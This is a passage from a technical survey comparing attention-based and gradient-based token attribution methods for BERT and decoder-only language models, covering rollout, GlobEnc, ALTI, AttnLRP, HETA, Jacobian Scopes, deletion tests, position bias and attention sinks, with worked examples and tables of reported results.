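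Suzuki and colleagues warn against comparing distances that have different whole-layer baselines. The residual connection probably explains much of the difference between these distances. Their two-step calculation follows only routes through the heads and holds the residual vector fixed, while the whole-layer calculation with a zero baseline includes that vector. If a token's share of its own new vector is 0.80 in one list and 0.05 in the other, the lists are at least 0.75 apart. When the baseline is the output position's own vector, that vector never changes, so it contributes zero in both calculations. The good agreement with this baseline may therefore apply only to what the heads bring in, and not to the old content that makes up most of a BERT vector.

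Suzuki and colleagues have not yet shown how LIG could close the gap across layers. They did not multiply its tables across layers or compare them with rollout. In one example sentence, they found that contributions spread from neighbouring words in early layers to the entire sentence in late ones, but they did not measure this trend across sentences.

Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, trains a small network to predict which words people would mark as important. For each word, the network receives 24 attention weights from BERT's last layer: one from the classification token to the word and one in the opposite direction, for each of 12 heads. Training used two of three tasks, and testing used the third. The score is F1, which combines how many of the selected words people had marked with how many marked words the method found:

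| Method | Film-review sentences | Grammatical errors | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Trained network | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

Rollout did worse than random choice on two of the three tasks. All the other established methods also did worse than random choice on the grammatical error task, so that task is a poor basis for ranking them.

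One of Mihaila's control experiments shows why agreement with people doesn't establish that an explanation reflects the model. On hate speech, a version that used only the weights from each word to the classification token reached 0.503, higher than the complete network. But these last-layer weights affect only the final hidden vectors of the words. The classifier reads only the final vector of the classification token, so the weights cannot influence the prediction. They predict what people find important because they correlate with the words' content.

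### How much of the gap the methods close

The methods differ most in how they treat the old vector, opposing contributions and nonlinear components:

| Method | Residual connection | Opposing contributions | Nonlinear components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout and flow | fixed at half | counted as positive | left out |
| GlobEnc | measured by vector length | counted as positive across routes | normalization held fixed, feed-forward effect mostly left out |
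| ALTI | measured by distance | reduced or set to zero | normalization held fixed, feed-forward block left out |
| DecompX | carried as a vector | allowed to cancel | attention weights held fixed |
| Value Zeroing | kept but not measured | counted as positive | recomputed, with attention weights held fixed |
| Chefer and colleagues | identity matrix added | negative products removed | handled by propagation rules |
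| LIG | depends on the baseline | may be negative | averaged along a path, within one layer |

No published test directly measures how much of the gap between a head's attention and its input contribution these methods close. Pascual and colleagues compared the two for each of BERT's 144 heads, whereas tests of tracing methods mostly combine the heads and look at the classification token or the prediction. The closest evidence comes from the GlobEnc experiment, where the correlation with gradient-times-input scores on film-review sentences rose from −0.24 with rollout to 0.77 with GlobEnc. That is a large improvement in ranking, but it doesn't mean that the method recovered 77% of the correct shares, because diluting the shares evenly leaves the correlation unchanged.

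Such a test is suitable for checking whether accounting for mixing brings attention closer to gradients, but much less so for judging faithfulness. At a single head with frozen weights, gradient times input is exactly the weighted value vector, and GlobEnc uses the length of the same vectors. Because the two methods share much of their calculation, some agreement is built into the test. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* raises another objection to this use of gradients, which is that different gradient methods often disagree.

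The tests that delete or replace words support this objection. GlobEnc's ranking is close to that of gradient times input on film-review sentences, but Ferrando and colleagues found that it identified influential words less well, with a comprehensiveness of 0.174 compared with 0.199. On masked agreement sentences, its correlation with blank-out was about zero. ALTI did better than GlobEnc in both kinds of test. A tracing method can therefore agree more closely with the gradient and still be poor at identifying the words the model needs. ALTI also did better than gradients in the deletion tests, so the gradient may sometimes be less accurate than a tracing method.

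## Where the gradient is the misleading measure

The experiments on BERT judged attention weights against the gradient, but the gradient has faults too. It describes the effect of infinitesimal changes to an embedding, whereas people who ask whether a word mattered usually want to know how the prediction would change without it. Gradient methods also disagree with one another and with other kinds of attribution. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

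### A saturated softmax

A softmax is saturated when one weight is so close to 1 that small changes in the scores hardly move it. Suppose a head with a fixed query of 1 reads only two words, each represented by a (value, key) vector. "River" is (1, 0) and "bank" is (0, $k$). The weight on "bank" is $\alpha=1/(1+e^{-k})$, and the output is $1-\alpha$, the weight left for "river". Like the separator in the earlier three-word example, "bank" has a value of zero but still lowers the output, which would be 1 without it.

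The derivative of the output with respect to the key of "bank" is $-\alpha(1-\alpha)$. This table compares it with the effect of the word's presence, which is the output minus what the output would be without "bank":

| Key of "bank" | Attention weight | Output | Derivative | Gradient times input | Effect of presence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | −0.197 | −0.197 | −0.731 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.119 | −0.105 | −0.210 | −0.881 |
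| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | −0.018 | −0.071 | −0.982 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | −0.0003 | −0.003 | −0.9997 |

As the key grows, "bank" determines more of the output, but the derivative through the attention pattern shrinks toward zero. With a key of 8, the word's effect is more than 350 times its gradient-times-input score.

The gradient norm hides this problem because it also includes the value path. The derivative with respect to the value of "bank" is 0.9997, so Hidden Token Attribution gives the word 99.95% of the contribution, almost exactly its attention weight. But that derivative measures the effect of changing the value of "bank", whereas the word affects this head only through its key. Attention weights and gradient norms can therefore agree closely in a concentrated head even when the gradient contains almost no information about how a word affects where the head attends. This weakens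 Pascual and colleagues' argument that high correlations within single heads validate the gradient method.

### Three gradient measures on one function

Take the function $f(a,b)=a^2b-2b$ at $a=1$, $b=3$, where its value is −3. Its gradient there is $(6,-1)$. With a baseline of (0, 0) for integrated gradients, the results are:

| Measure | $a$ | $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 6 | 1 | 7 |
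| Gradient times input | 6 | −3 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | −5 | −3 |
| Value of $f$ minus its value with that input at zero | 3 | −3 | 0 |

The gradient's size correctly identifies $a$ as the input to which $f$ is most sensitive, but it omits the sign, so it doesn't show that raising $b$ lowers $f$. Gradient times input keeps the sign, but its scores add up to 3 when the function's value is −3. Integrated gradients accounts for the full difference between the baseline and the input, and it ranks $b$ first, but its scores depend on the baseline. The score of $a$ is 2 from (0, 0), 3 from (0, 3), and 0 from (1, 0), because $a$ doesn't change from that last baseline.

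Gradient methods give each of the hundreds of entries in a token embedding its own attribution score, and a researcher has to combine these into one score for the token. Ferrando and colleagues used either the Euclidean norm or the average absolute value, for both gradient times input and integrated gradients. Both choices discard the sign, so a token that lowers the predicted class's score can rank as high as one that raises it.

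Layer normalization causes a different failure because it cancels the effect of multiplying a vector by a positive number. It turns (2, −2), (4, −4) and (0.2, −0.2) all into (1, −1). Adding the same number to both entries doesn't change the output either, so every derivative of the output with respect to these two entries is zero, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Yet replacing (2, −2) with (0, 0) changes the output from (1, −1) to (0, 0).

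### Propagation rules that preserve the total

In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) traced the gradient's unreliability to attention heads and layer normalization. They scored each entry by gradient times input, $R(x_i)=x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$, and checked whether each component conserves the total, meaning that its input scores and output scores have the same sum. If every component does, the token scores add up to the prediction.

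For layer normalization without its learned scale and offset, they found that

$$\sum_iR(x_i)=\frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}(x)}\sum_iR(y_i),$$

where $y$ is the normalized vector and $\epsilon$ is the small constant in the denominator. With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon=10^{-5}$, only about one part in 100,000 of the total passes through. Individual entries can still have large positive and negative scores, which is why a norm taken over them need not vanish.

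In an attention head, the total changes because the inputs also determine the weights. Let $x_i$ be the vectors that supply keys and values, $x'_j$ those that supply queries, and $y_j$ the outputs. For inputs and scores centred at zero, Ali and colleagues derive

$$\sum_iR(x_i)+\sum_jR(x'_j)=\sum_jR(y_j)+2\sum_j\mathrm{Cov}_j(s_j,x)^\top\frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}.$$

The covariance, taken under the attention distribution, measures how the scores $s_j$ vary together with the vectors. Gradient times input counts it twice because each score is a product of a query and a key, and both receive credit. The two-word head follows the same equation. With a key of 2, "river" receives 0.119, "bank" −0.210 and the query −0.210. These sum to −0.301, while the output is 0.119.

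Ali and colleagues therefore treat the attention weights and the normalization's standard deviation as constants during back-propagation. Attention and normalization then become linear, and gradient times input preserves the total. In code, this only requires detaching the constants from the gradient computation, so the method is no slower than ordinary gradient times input. Carrying vectors forward through a frozen network treats attention and normalization the same way.

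They checked that the scores now added up to the output in a film-review model and an image-graph model. They then added or removed features in order of their scores, using datasets of reviews, tweets, dialogue, image graphs and molecules. On most tasks, their method did better than plain gradient times input, last-layer attention, attention rollout, attention flow, and Chefer and colleagues' gradient-weighted attention.

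Conservation doesn't guarantee that each score is right, though. In the two-word head with a key of 2, Ali and colleagues' rule scores "river" 0.119 and "bank" 0. The scores add up to the output exactly, but removing "bank" would raise the output by 0.881.

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat and colleagues, 2024) keeps the attention pattern in the calculation. Where a head multiplies a weight by a value, the method gives half the relevance to each. It then passes the weights' half back through a linear approximation of the softmax. If $R_i$ is the relevance of weight $\alpha_i$, the score $s_i$ receives

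$$R(s_i)=s_i\Big(R_i-\alpha_i\sum_mR_m\Big),$$

and the query and key divide this equally. Conservation holds here only if one also counts the constant term of the linear approximation. Achtibat and colleagues reported more faithful attributions than competing methods on models including LLaMA 2 and Mixtral 8x7b. In the two-word head, their rule gives "bank" about −0.05 for a key of 2, so the word does receive some credit. For a key of 8 the score is only −0.0007, because the approximation still uses the local slope of the softmax and therefore fades as it saturates.

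### Jacobian Scopes on six language models

Such examples show that gradients can fail, but not how often they do in trained models. *Jacobian Scopes* provides some evidence from decoder-only models. Its three scores, each the length of $v^\top J_t$ for token $t$, differ in the direction $v$:

- Semantic Scope uses the output weights of one candidate word, so it is the ordinary gradient norm of that word's score.
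- Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change to the final hidden vector most alters the whole distribution over next words.
- Temperature Scope uses the direction of the final hidden vector itself. Lengthening this vector makes the model more confident without changing the order of the words.

Fisher Scope gets around an awkward property of gradients. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, is zero when nothing has changed, and so is its gradient. Its second derivative isn't zero, however, and one can write it in terms of the ordinary Jacobian:

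$$\mathrm{KL}(\delta)\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^\top J_t^\top F J_t\,\delta,\qquad F=W^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)W,$$

where $p$ is the predicted distribution and $W$ is the output matrix. Fisher Scope uses only the leading direction of $F$. On average this direction accounts for about 37% of the total sensitivity in the smaller LLaMA model, but adding up to 255 more directions improved the test scores only slightly.

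The tests used 1,000 passages from LAMBADA, where predicting the last word requires the wider context, and 1,000 German-to-English translations from IWSLT2017. For each method, the researchers replaced the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and recorded the fall in the log-probability of the correct next token. The table gives the area between the original and reduced log-probabilities on LAMBADA, with more negative values meaning a larger fall.

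| Method | LLaMA-3.2 1B | LLaMA-3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Gemma-3 1B | Gemma-3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | −0.26 | −0.23 | −0.35 | −0.29 | −0.42 | −0.29 |
| Integrated gradients | −1.19 | −0.69 | −1.71 | −1.39 | −0.69 | −1.50 |
| Gradient times input | −1.28 | −1.12 | −1.72 | −1.39 | −1.56 | −1.70 |
| Semantic Scope | −1.30 | −1.16 | −1.68 | −1.34 | −1.64 | −1.78 |
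| Temperature Scope | −1.32 | −1.17 | −1.86 | −1.55 | −1.66 | −1.78 |
| Fisher Scope | −1.32 | −1.17 | −1.77 | −1.41 | −1.67 | −1.81 |

All the gradient methods did better than a random order, usually by a wide margin, so local derivatives help find tokens whose removal matters. The best Scope significantly beat the best established method in 10 of 12 comparisons across the two datasets. But these differences are small compared with the gap from random, and the researchers chose the best of three Scopes and the best of two baselines on the same passages they used for the significance tests. The plain gradient norm and gradient times input each did better in six of the 12 comparisons, which gives no general reason to prefer either. None of the comparisons included an attention-based method.

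Integrated gradients did worse than the plain gradient norm in seven of the 12 cases, although it was designed to overcome the limits of a purely local gradient. *Jacobian Scopes* attributes this to its path, which starts with every embedding at zero. Near that baseline, the gradients were large and fell mostly on the earliest tokens, regardless of their meaning. Normalization probably contributes, because shrinking a vector to 5% of its length leaves its normalized form unchanged but makes the derivative through the normalization 20 times as large. On BERT, Ferrando and colleagues found that integrated gradients did better than the gradient norm. Their baseline was made of mask tokens, which BERT was trained with. This may explain the difference, although the models and tasks also differed.

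### Second derivatives

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, try to recover influence in regions where the gradient is close to zero. For a decoder-only model predicting a target token, their score for input token $i$ is

$$A_i=M_i\big(0.5\,S_i+0.5\,K_i\big).$$

The factor $M_i$ comes from an attention rollout towards the target position, weighted by the sizes of the value vectors. $S_i$ estimates the size of the second derivatives of the target's log-probability with respect to the token's embedding. $K_i$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions with the token present and with it masked.

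Their motivating example is a function that outputs $x_1+x_2-2$ when this is positive and zero otherwise. At (0, 0) its gradient is zero, and integrated gradients from (−1, −1) also gives zero, yet raising $x_1$ to 2.1 changes the output. This shows a limit of both methods, but the second derivatives at (0, 0) are also zero. A smooth version, $\log(1+e^z)$ with $z=x_1+x_2-2$, has the same problem. At $z=-5$, its slope and second derivative are both about 0.007.

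Second derivatives don't correct the gradient's error when the softmax is saturated either. If the key of "bank" drops from 8 to 0, the output rises by 0.50. The gradient predicts a rise of 0.003, and adding the second-order term raises the prediction to only 0.013. The masking term $K_i$ is better suited to such cases because it compares the model's actual predictions with and without the token.

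Pramanik and colleagues tested HETA on four models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and reported strong results. In one test, they changed the answer in a text and deleted tokens in the order given by each method. The average score over the four models was 0.63 for HETA, 0.32 for integrated gradients and 0.24 for attention rollout. HETA scored 0.53 without second derivatives, 0.49 without the masking term and 0.45 without the attention factor. Second derivatives therefore contributed the least of the three parts and account for only about a third of HETA's lead over integrated gradients.

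In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, they also replaced each token's contribution to the target position with one recorded in a different run. The effect on the prediction had a rank correlation of 0.78 with HETA's scores, 0.49 with rollout and 0.41 with token gradients. By this measure, the gradient matched the tokens' effects less closely than rollout, which traces attention through the layers.

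Some of the figures need checking, however. By definition, the measure of how well attributions find the answer should lie between −1 and 1, but HETA's scores on it range from 4.25 to 5.10. The reported running time on GPT-J is also the same for sequences of 512 and 1,024 tokens, at 455 seconds per 1,000 examples. HETA also has an advantage in deletion tests because it masks tokens to calculate its scores. Ferrando and colleagues cite evidence that such tests favour methods that alter the input.

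### Deletion tests as referee

Deletion tests seem suitable for settling the dispute because they change the input, or another point in the network, and observe the model directly. Serrano and Smith removed individual attention weights by setting them to zero and rescaling the rest. In the two-word head, removing the weight on "bank" this way correctly raises the output to 1. But the derivative with respect to that weight, with the other weight held fixed, is the value of "bank", which is 0. Serrano and Smith's finding that gradients often rank weights better than the weights' sizes do is therefore a tendency in the classifiers they tested, and it can fail in a particular head.

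Their test concerns the vectors an attention layer receives, so it can't show how much the layer's output depends on the original words. A researcher has to alter the words to measure that, and there is no neutral way to do so. Removing a word shifts the positions of later words and may leave an ungrammatical sentence. Replacing its embedding with zeros preserves the sentence length but gives the model a vector it never saw in training.

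In the two-word head, replacing "bank" with a zero vector doesn't remove it from the softmax. Its key becomes 0, the two words share the attention equally, and the output is 0.5, whereas removing "bank" would give 1. If the replacement has a value of 2 and a key of 3, the output is 1.95. All three outputs are correct for the change made, but they give different estimates of how much "bank" matters.

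The same problem occurs in real models. *Jacobian Scopes* repeated its tests with padding tokens, which normally fill unused space, in place of zero vectors. These are the results for two models on translation:

| Method | Gemma-3 4B, zero vectors | Gemma-3 4B, padding | Qwen2.5 3B, zero vectors | Qwen2.5 3B, padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | −0.18 | −0.14 | −0.20 | −0.45 |
| Integrated gradients | −1.34 | −0.42 | −1.12 | −1.80 |
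| Gradient times input | −1.17 | −0.43 | −1.11 | −1.80 |
| Semantic Scope | −1.06 | −0.42 | −1.01 | −1.58 |
| Temperature Scope | −0.99 | −0.48 | −1.20 | −2.02 |
| Fisher Scope | −1.20 | −0.46 | −1.15 | −1.85 |

On Gemma-3 4B, Temperature Scope goes from the worst of the five gradient methods to the best. On the smaller Gemma model, padding nearly removes the differences between methods. All five score −0.80 or −0.81 on LAMBADA, compared with a range of −0.69 to −1.67 with zero vectors. Qwen's ranking is much more stable, but its padding token also marks the end of a text, and the researchers wanted to avoid that kind of filler because it can attract heavy attention.

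The large drops in probability may also partly reflect how badly the altered input disrupts the model, not only the loss of relevant evidence. If the removal rates enter the formula as fractions, Fisher Scope's score of −1.17 for LLaMA-3.2 3B on LAMBADA means that log-probability falls by 7.8 on average. The correct word then becomes about 2,400 times less likely, compared with about five times for random removal.

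Deleting words one at a time can also miss evidence that appears twice. If either "river" or "stream" is enough for a classifier to recognize a text about geography, removing only one doesn't change the prediction. Removing the top-ranked words together helps if the attribution method ranks both highly.

Sarpong and Commey point out that every such test needs a definition of an absent feature. Researchers can substitute a reference value or average over inputs that could plausibly occur with the remaining words. These methods generally give different answers when words depend on one another, as they do in ordinary language.

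### Choosing a measure

Each measure is appropriate for a particular question:

| Measure | Question |
|---|---|
| Attention weight | How does the head divide its weight among the positions it reads? |
| Weighted value vector | What does each position add to the head's sum under those weights? |
| Gradient norm, including Hidden Token Attribution | How sensitive is the output to a very small change in each input? |
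| Gradient times input with attention and normalization held fixed | How does the output divide among the inputs, given the attention pattern and scaling the model computed? |
| Integrated gradients | How does the change in output between a chosen baseline and the actual input divide among the inputs? |
| Deletion or replacement | How does the output change if a specific replacement takes the word's place? |

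By this standard, Pascual and colleagues' results show that attention weights in BERT's later layers are a poor guide to which words a head's output is most sensitive to. To find out which words could be replaced with little effect on that output, a researcher would still have to run the word-replacement test described earlier, with several replacements for each word.

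## The gap in decoder-only language models

The causal mask in a decoder-only model keeps attention heads from reading later positions, so information mixes only from earlier tokens into later hidden vectors. Decoder-only models also tend to put a large share of their attention on the first token, though that token adds very little to the heads' outputs. Both differences from BERT affect how much attention weights and gradient attribution disagree.

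### How causal masking favours early tokens

The first position can attend only to itself, so its hidden vector never contains information from other tokens. Every later position can receive information from the first token directly or through any position in between, and the number of such routes grows quickly with distance and depth. In a model with 12 layers of one head each, the final hidden vector at the tenth position can be reached by one route from the tenth token, 12 from the ninth, and 167,960 from the first.

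Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, worked out what follows for networks with one head per layer and no residual connections, normalization or feed-forward blocks. After layers 0 to $t$, the vector at position $i$ is a weighted sum of the original inputs, and input $j$ has the weight

$$P_{ij}^{(t)}=\big(A^{(t)}A^{(t-1)}\cdots A^{(0)}\big)_{ij},$$

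where each $A$ is a layer's attention matrix. This is attention rollout without the residual term. In such a network it is also exactly what a gradient norm with frozen attention weights would give, because every token passes through the same value matrices and these cancel in the normalization.

Wu and colleagues proved that $P_{i1}^{(t)}$ approaches 1 at every position as layers are added, provided the weight matrices stay bounded. The first position attends only to itself, so it keeps all of the first token's content. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so every other position takes in a little more of that content at each layer. Limiting heads to a window of recent tokens slows this collapse but doesn't prevent it.

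Positional encodings pull in the opposite direction. ALiBi, for example, lowers a head's score for a token by a fixed amount $m$ for each step of distance. In a single layer the nearest tokens then get the most weight, but over several layers the share of a token $x$ steps back is proportional, up to constant factors, to

$$\binom{t+x}{x}e^{-xm},$$

which peaks at about $x=t/(e^m-1)$. If the penalty halves the weight at every step, a single layer favours the token itself, whereas after 12 layers the largest share belongs to tokens about 11 positions back. Each layer's attention map would still show a preference for the nearest tokens.

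Wu and colleagues tested the theory on small attention-only networks that had to find which of eight items matched a query. In training, the match was equally likely to be at any position. In the tests, they put identical items at two positions and varied which one counted as correct. Deeper networks favoured the earlier position more strongly, whichever positional encoding they used.

### Residual connections and the shape of the bias

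Large language models do not collapse onto their first token, and Wu and colleagues left this discrepancy open. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, explain it by the residual connection. They give attention a share $\lambda$ in each layer and the old vector the rest, so that each layer's matrix becomes $(1-\lambda)I+\lambda A$. A three-word input shows how much $\lambda$ matters. Suppose every position in "river bank flooded" divides its attention equally among the positions it can see. After 12 layers, the vector at "flooded" has these shares:

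| Attention share $\lambda$ | river | bank | flooded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no residual connection) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.5 (standard rollout) | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.437 |

With a small $\lambda$, the first and last words both contribute more than the middle one. Herasimchyk and colleagues proved that the long-run outcome depends on the sum of $\lambda$ over all layers. Later tokens keep part of their share at any depth if the sum stays finite, but the first token's share approaches 100% if the sum grows without limit. A constant $\lambda$ of 0.1 therefore only delays the collapse, and "river" would have 99% after 100 layers.

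They tested this on ten language models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. For each layer, they estimated $\lambda$ from the lengths of the old vector, the attention update and their sum. Under their formula, an update of length 2 added at right angles to a vector of length 10 gets a share of about 0.11, far below the fixed 0.5 in standard rollout. They then compared rollout with the gradient of the predicted word's probability, averaged by position over 1,000 web texts of 256 tokens. The score is the earth mover's distance as a fraction of the text's length, so 0.60 means the shares have to move 60% of that length on average.

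| Model | Measured $\lambda$ | Residual fixed at half | No residual connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPT 30B | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| BLOOM 176B | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| MPT 7B | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

Across all ten models and three text collections, the mean distance was 0.09 with the measured $\lambda$, 0.60 with the fixed half and 0.62 without the residual connection. All three versions use the same attention matrices, so the improvement comes entirely from the residual share. The GlobEnc experiment had already found that a fixed half is a poor estimate in BERT, and these results show the same in much larger decoders.

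The result concerns positions rather than words, because averaging over 1,000 texts removes whatever was particular to each one. For the models with ALiBi, the attention scores also excluded content, leaving only the mask and the distance penalty. A method could match the average profile perfectly and still rank the words of any one sentence badly.

### Attention sinks

Attention maps in real decoder-only models don't look like these smooth profiles, because many heads put most of their weight on the first token regardless of the text, the attention sink mentioned earlier. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports the share of heads in Meta's Llama 3.1 models whose average weight on the first token exceeds 0.8: 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion and 78% in the 405-billion.

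Most of this weight adds little to the heads' outputs. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens, although its hidden vectors are very long. Its keys are also short, but they point in nearly the same direction as the queries, which is enough to give the token a high attention weight. Barbero and colleagues examined one head in Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker at the start of the text. The marker had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest, so the head outputs almost nothing unless the previous token is an apostrophe.

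The first position in a decoder can attend only to itself, so it can't store context from the whole sentence as BERT's separator can. If every text starts with the same marker, the hidden vectors at that position are the same for every text. In the scalar mixing model, if a head gives the first token a weight of 0.8, its input contribution therefore differs from its attention distribution by at most 0.2 in total variation, because only the remaining 0.2 of its weight falls on mixed vectors.

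Real gradients can depart from this because, as in the Pre-Norm models described earlier, normalization makes a head less sensitive to a position the longer its hidden vector is. Suppose the first token's hidden vector is 100 times as long as the others. Leaving aside the softmax path and the directions of the vectors, a weight of 0.8 on it then counts like 0.008, and its gradient share falls to

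$$\frac{0.8/100}{0.8/100+0.2}\approx0.04 .$$

Differentiating with respect to the normalized vector instead gives a share of 0.8 again. In BERT this choice hardly matters, since the vectors entering a head have similar lengths. In a decoder with attention sinks, the attention weights and the previous-layer contribution can disagree completely within a single head, even without any mixing.

Like the separator in the three-word example, a sink with a short value vector still matters because it keeps weight away from other tokens. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues observed this in image transformers (*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, 2026). When a sink's value vector was very short, setting it to zero barely changed the final representations, but removing the attention to the sink disrupted them. The researchers also found a second type of sink, mostly in deeper layers, that has a value vector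 of normal length and adds the same vector to many positions. The two types look alike on an attention map. In a decoder, a sink at the first position could add only a constant vector to other positions, but a sink further into the text could pass on information from earlier tokens.

### Do sinks limit mixing?

Barbero and colleagues argue that models learn sinks because they would otherwise mix too much. Their starting point is a bound on the Jacobian from token $i$ to the final vector at position $j$, with the attention weights held fixed:

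$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial e_j^L}{\partial e_i^0}\right\rVert\le C^L\sum_{\text{paths }i\to j}\bar\alpha^{(L)}\cdots\bar\alpha^{(1)} .$$

Each $\bar\alpha$ adds up the heads' weights for one step of the path, plus a constant for the residual connection when the path stays at the same token, and $C$ limits how much any layer can amplify a change. Paths between other tokens can't use the weight that heads put on the first token. If two successive heads each put only 0.2 of their weight on the rest of the text, a path through both carries at most 0.04. This is only an upper bound, so it can't show that a model without sinks would be too sensitive.

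To test the idea, Barbero and colleagues changed a single word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and recorded how far the change spread. It spread much further after they removed the marker at the start, and the attention maps became smoother. But removing the marker may also disrupt the model in other ways, so part of the effect in Gemma could come from the unfamiliar input. In small models they trained with a fixed marker, leaving it out eliminated the sinks but also raised the validation loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

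Attention sinks became more common as context length grew in a set of trained models that differed only in that length. Each model had about 120 million parameters and was trained on 5 billion tokens. Sinks were almost absent with contexts of 128 tokens, and validation losses stayed comparable as contexts grew. Sinks also formed on the first token when the training texts had no fixed marker there, which suggests that the position matters more than the token. The increase in sinks across the Llama models points the same way, but those models differ in width, depth and number of heads at once.

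Broad attention doesn't have to make tokens more alike, which leaves a gap in the argument. For example, a head might subtract half of what it reads. If it reads only its own position, it halves each token's vector and leaves the angles between tokens unchanged. If it spreads its attention evenly, it subtracts mostly what the tokens have in common, so they become more distinct. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues, 2026) derives the conditions for both outcomes and checks them in four models, including LLaMA3-8B and Mistral-7B. The exception was rare. In most heads, more even attention made the tokens more similar, which supports Barbero and colleagues' premise.

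A head can also avoid mixing tokens by having each token attend only to itself, so the need to avoid mixing doesn't explain why models use sinks in particular. Súkeník and colleagues show that sinks often require smaller model weights than this diagonal pattern, so training with a penalty on large weights would favour sinks. They also prove that, under conditions they verified in trained models, a head outputs zero for a token exactly when it sends that token's attention to the sink.

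Other researchers explain sinks without reference to mixing. They propose that a head puts its weight on a sink when it has nothing useful to gather, much as Clark and colleagues explained the attention on BERT's separator. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) supports this with evidence that sinks shrink or disappear when a model can switch a head off with a gate or use a modified softmax. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) argues that models can't solve certain tasks that depend on a trigger without sinks. The Gemma head triggered by an apostrophe fits this description. But switching a head off also stops it from mixing, so the effect of gates on sinks fits both explanations.

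### Attention pooled over a whole model

Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, compared attention with gradients in a current decoder and found much better agreement than the results for late BERT heads would suggest. But they pooled attention across all heads and measured influence on the model's final output.

For each token $s$, they add up the weight it receives from every head $h$ at every position $t$, multiplied by the length of the vector the head writes from it:

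$$a_s\propto\sum_h\sum_{t\ge s}\alpha^h_{ts}\,\lVert W_O^hv_s^h\rVert .$$

They call the result marginal attention. The corresponding gradient measure adds up the Jacobian norms from the token's embedding to the logits $f_t$, the scores for all possible next tokens, at every position:

$$j_s\propto\sum_{t\ge s}\left\lVert\frac{\partial f_t}{\partial e_s^0}\right\rVert_F .$$

Complete Jacobians would take a great deal of computation, because the output has an entry for every token in the vocabulary, so Maiorca and colleagues estimated the norms with random vectors. If the entries of $v$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of $\lVert v^\top J\rVert^2$ equals $\lVert J\rVert_F^2$, and each $v^\top J$ needs only one backward pass.

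Maiorca and colleagues ran the comparison on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with 336 heads, using 85 documents from different domains and a sample of output positions in each. Early tokens can affect more outputs than late ones, so both measures would be higher for them and would correlate for that reason alone. To prevent this, the researchers ranked the scores and subtracted the average for each of 50 sections of the document. The remaining Spearman correlation averaged 0.635. It was 0.534 when they left out the lengths of the written vectors, and 0.022 when they compared attention from one document with influence from another.

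The drop to 0.534 shows that weighting by length helps, which is expected if much of the attention goes to tokens with short value vectors. A correlation of 0.635 still leaves about 60% of the variance in the adjusted ranks unexplained. Because it is a rank correlation, it also would not change if all the shares were diluted evenly.

### From one layer to several

Maiorca and colleagues explain the agreement by starting with a single attention layer with frozen weights. Gradient times input then gives each head's weighted value vector, as before, and marginal attention sums the lengths of these vectors over the heads. Marginal attention still differs from the Frobenius norm of the layer's Jacobian in two ways. It measures each head's Jacobian only along the actual input vector, whereas the Frobenius norm covers all directions. It also adds the lengths of the heads' vectors, whereas the layer's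 Jacobian adds the heads' matrices, which can partly cancel.

Their appendix measures the cancellation. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the norm of the summed matrices is 39% of the sum of the separate norms, compared with 42% for perfectly orthogonal heads. In four trained models, this ratio was 3% to 17% below the orthogonal value, and the two ways of adding ranked the tokens almost identically, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98. So heads within a layer cancel little of one another's contributions.

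The step to several layers is less secure. If layer $l$ adds $J_l$ to the identity that the residual connection supplies, the complete Jacobian is

$$J=\prod_l(I+J_l)=I+\sum_lJ_l+\text{products of two or more }J_l .$$

The terms $J_l$ are paths that pass through one layer's heads and otherwise follow the residual connection. Marginal attention sums these terms, as if every layer's attention still referred to the original tokens. Rollout instead multiplies the layers together.

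The products represent the longer paths, which do the mixing. They wouldn't change the ranking if later layers gave every position the same total attention, since each token would then gain in the same proportion. Causal masking prevents this, because every position can attend to the first token but only the last position can attend to the last token. Maiorca and colleagues suggest that the resulting error depends mostly on position, an effect their comparison removes. They also argue that long paths are weak. If the matrices of successive heads had random orientations, each extra head would multiply a path's contribution, relative to the usual bound, by about $\sqrt{d_h/d}$, which is 0.29 for BERT-base.

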